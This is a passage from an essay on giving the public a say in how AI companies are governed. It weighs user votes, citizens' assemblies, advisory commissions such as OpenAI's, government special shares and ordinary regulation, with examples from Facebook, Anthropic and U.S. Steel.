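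An election avoids that problem but requires someone to decide who may vote. Workers at large German companies elect up to half of the supervisory board, and their employer can identify them from its payroll, but nobody keeps a similar list of the people AI affects.

A company knows who its users are, so it could let them vote. From 2009 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, and promised to obey the result if 30% of them took part. In December 2012 it proposed several changes, including an end to the votes. About 669,000 people took part, and 88% of them opposed the changes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was less than 0.07%, and the company made the changes anyway. An election for AI trustees would probably suffer from the same rational ignorance, and the few who voted might follow a celebrity or a well-funded campaign.

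### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly deals with low turnout by choosing a few people at random, paying them for their time and giving them evidence to study. Bennett and Claassen, in *Taming the Corporate Leviathan*, propose using this method to assess all large companies. An assembly would write a marking scheme for companies' contributions to the public good. Every few years a smaller jury, also chosen at random, would mark each company against the scheme. Companies with poor marks would pay a tax that funded a subsidy for those with good ones.

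A larger randomly selected group is more likely to reflect public opinion. Suppose 60% of people would want a company to delay a release. Before any discussion, a random jury of 12 would have a majority for delay only about two-thirds of the time, while an assembly of 150 would have one about 99% of the time. It therefore makes sense to give an assembly the disputed choice about values and a jury the narrower task of applying the scheme.

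The tax would also have to be large. If a company gains $5 billion by skipping three months of safety tests, a 1% tax on its annual revenue of $35 billion would cost it only $350 million. The tax would have to exceed 14% of revenue to remove the whole gain.

An assembly can instead give its decisions directly to the company. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests a rotating council of experts and members of the public, which could hold a board seat or work under a contract, like the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions about online posts. The council's rulings could be binding or advisory. Binding rulings give members a reason to take the work seriously, but directors would then be legally responsible for the company even though the council made its most contentious decisions.

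Advisory assemblies often disappoint the people who serve on them. In 2019 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly of 150 citizens "without filter". The government later dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

#### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

OpenAI's consultation gave the public less of a say than that. In April 2025, while it still planned to end the nonprofit's control, the company set up a commission to advise it on the nonprofit's charitable work. The advisers included Dolores Huerta, a labour organiser, and Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, which belonged to the coalition opposing OpenAI's plan. They heard from more than 500 people and reported in July. OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community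 groups, from which it later made grants to 208 organisations.

The people consulted probably influenced where some of the money went. But OpenAI chose the advisers, decided what to ask them and kept the right to ignore their answers. It asked how a charity should help communities, but not whether the charity should control the company or when the company should release a model.

Anthropic has consulted the public about how its models behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to ask about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude. The exercise gave the public a small influence on a product, but Anthropic decided which principle to adopt.

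### A share for the state

A government could hold a special share that lets it veto certain decisions. The United States obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel, covering decisions such as closing plants and moving the headquarters. That September, the company dropped a plan to wind down work at a plant in Illinois after officials threatened to use the veto. The share quickly protected voters' jobs, which governments often find easier to defend than the interests of people abroad.

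The American government has already influenced an AI release without such a share. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its model Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that officials had no specific legal authority to block the release and no set threshold for doing so. They reportedly worried that the model could be useful for cyberattacks and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve new customers and the government at once. A special share with published terms would make such interventions more predictable, but the government would still have its own interest as a customer.

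Ordinary stock raises different problems. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls a proposal for government equity stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". One problem is that sharing in the profits gives a state a reason to want faster growth, whereas a special share can carry a veto without a dividend.

Bennett and Claassen also discuss a plan to give every citizen a share in a collective fund. The fund would own stock in many companies, and citizens would tell it how to vote. But even a very large fund could not outvote Anthropic's founders.

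### Objections and replies

People will try to influence anyone who has power over a trillion-dollar company. Bennett and Claassen recount that in the early United States, legislatures created each business corporation by a separate act and gave it a public purpose, such as building a canal. Many charters lasted only ten or thirty years. Each charter was valuable to a particular group of investors, who therefore had good reason to buy favors. As applications multiplied, legislators could no longer examine them properly. The states eventually replaced this system with general laws that let anyone form a company.

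Special shares and appointed commissions would carry some risk of capture, because a few identifiable people would make decisions worth billions to one company. Citizens chosen at random are harder to capture, because a company cannot cultivate them for years beforehand and they do not need campaign money afterwards. The company could still try to influence the experts who brief them, so an independent body would have to choose those experts.

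Companies can also use direct democracy. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that Uber, Lyft and other firms spent $200 million in 2020 on a successful California measure that exempted them from giving drivers full employment benefits. In December 2025 OpenAI filed its own child safety initiative, which largely repeated existing law, to compete with a stricter one from the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The two merged their proposals a month later.

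The public could also choose badly, for example by demanding free access to a dangerous model or banning a useful one after a frightening news story. This is a serious objection to letting users elect directors after a short campaign, but a weaker one to an assembly that spends several weekends questioning experts. None of these proposals would let the public override safety laws, and directors with large shareholdings have biases too.

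Assemblies take time, which an AI company in a close race may not have. If a three-month delay costs $5 billion, each month of deliberation costs about $1.7 billion. An assembly could avoid most of this delay by setting policy in advance, for example by deciding once a year which kinds of systems should be released to hospitals before they are released to the general public. It would still be too slow for an emergency, when someone has to be able to stop a release within hours.

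Investors may also refuse to fund a company that outsiders can direct. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that investors are generally wary of companies owned by purpose trusts. If the prospect of a public veto had lowered Anthropic's share price by 10%, the same offering would have raised about $8 billion less. Investors did accept control by the founders, who own a great deal of stock, but a citizens' assembly would own none.

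A company that dislikes its overseers can sometimes move or change its form. Elon Musk moved SpaceX from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his Tesla pay package, a decision that a higher court later reversed. xAI dropped its public benefit status. A regulator that covered only companies with a public mission would encourage more of them to abandon it.

Most of these proposals would also give power to the residents of one country, or even one state. Writing from India, Sharma and Monalisa ask in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* why the pace of development should depend mainly on companies that gain by moving first. A Californian commission would not fully address their concern. An assembly of 150 people that matched the world's population would have about 27 Indians and 6 Americans. In 2021, 100 people chosen by lot from around the world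 met online to discuss climate change, but no government had to act on what they said. A national assembly could reserve seats for foreigners, though voters might object if they lost jobs because of those members' decisions.

### The case for ordinary regulation

Many critics would rather regulate what companies do than change their internal structures. De Brún and Satija describe public benefit status as a "mirage of altruism" that helps technology companies avoid regulation. Tallarita warns that relying on AI companies to regulate themselves "could be a fatal mistake". A general law also reduces the risk of special favors, since a company that lobbies for a weaker rule shares the benefit with its rivals.

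Companies also influence general laws. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government halt the training of a model only by convincing one particular federal court that the danger was imminent and no milder measure would work. An order would expire after 45 days, and the bill would also stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin is a critic describing a leaked text, and Congress might never pass the bill, but a company whose mission is to benefit humanity evidently also wants a say in how officials may stop it.

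Regulation is the better way to set safety limits, because everyone needs protection from a dangerous model, whatever the legal form of its developer. A law requiring specific tests before release would also apply to Google and Meta, and a company could not escape it by giving up its mission. But the law would still leave many choices to company directors, such as whether hospitals or the general public should get a new medical AI system first, and the public would have had no part in choosing those directors.
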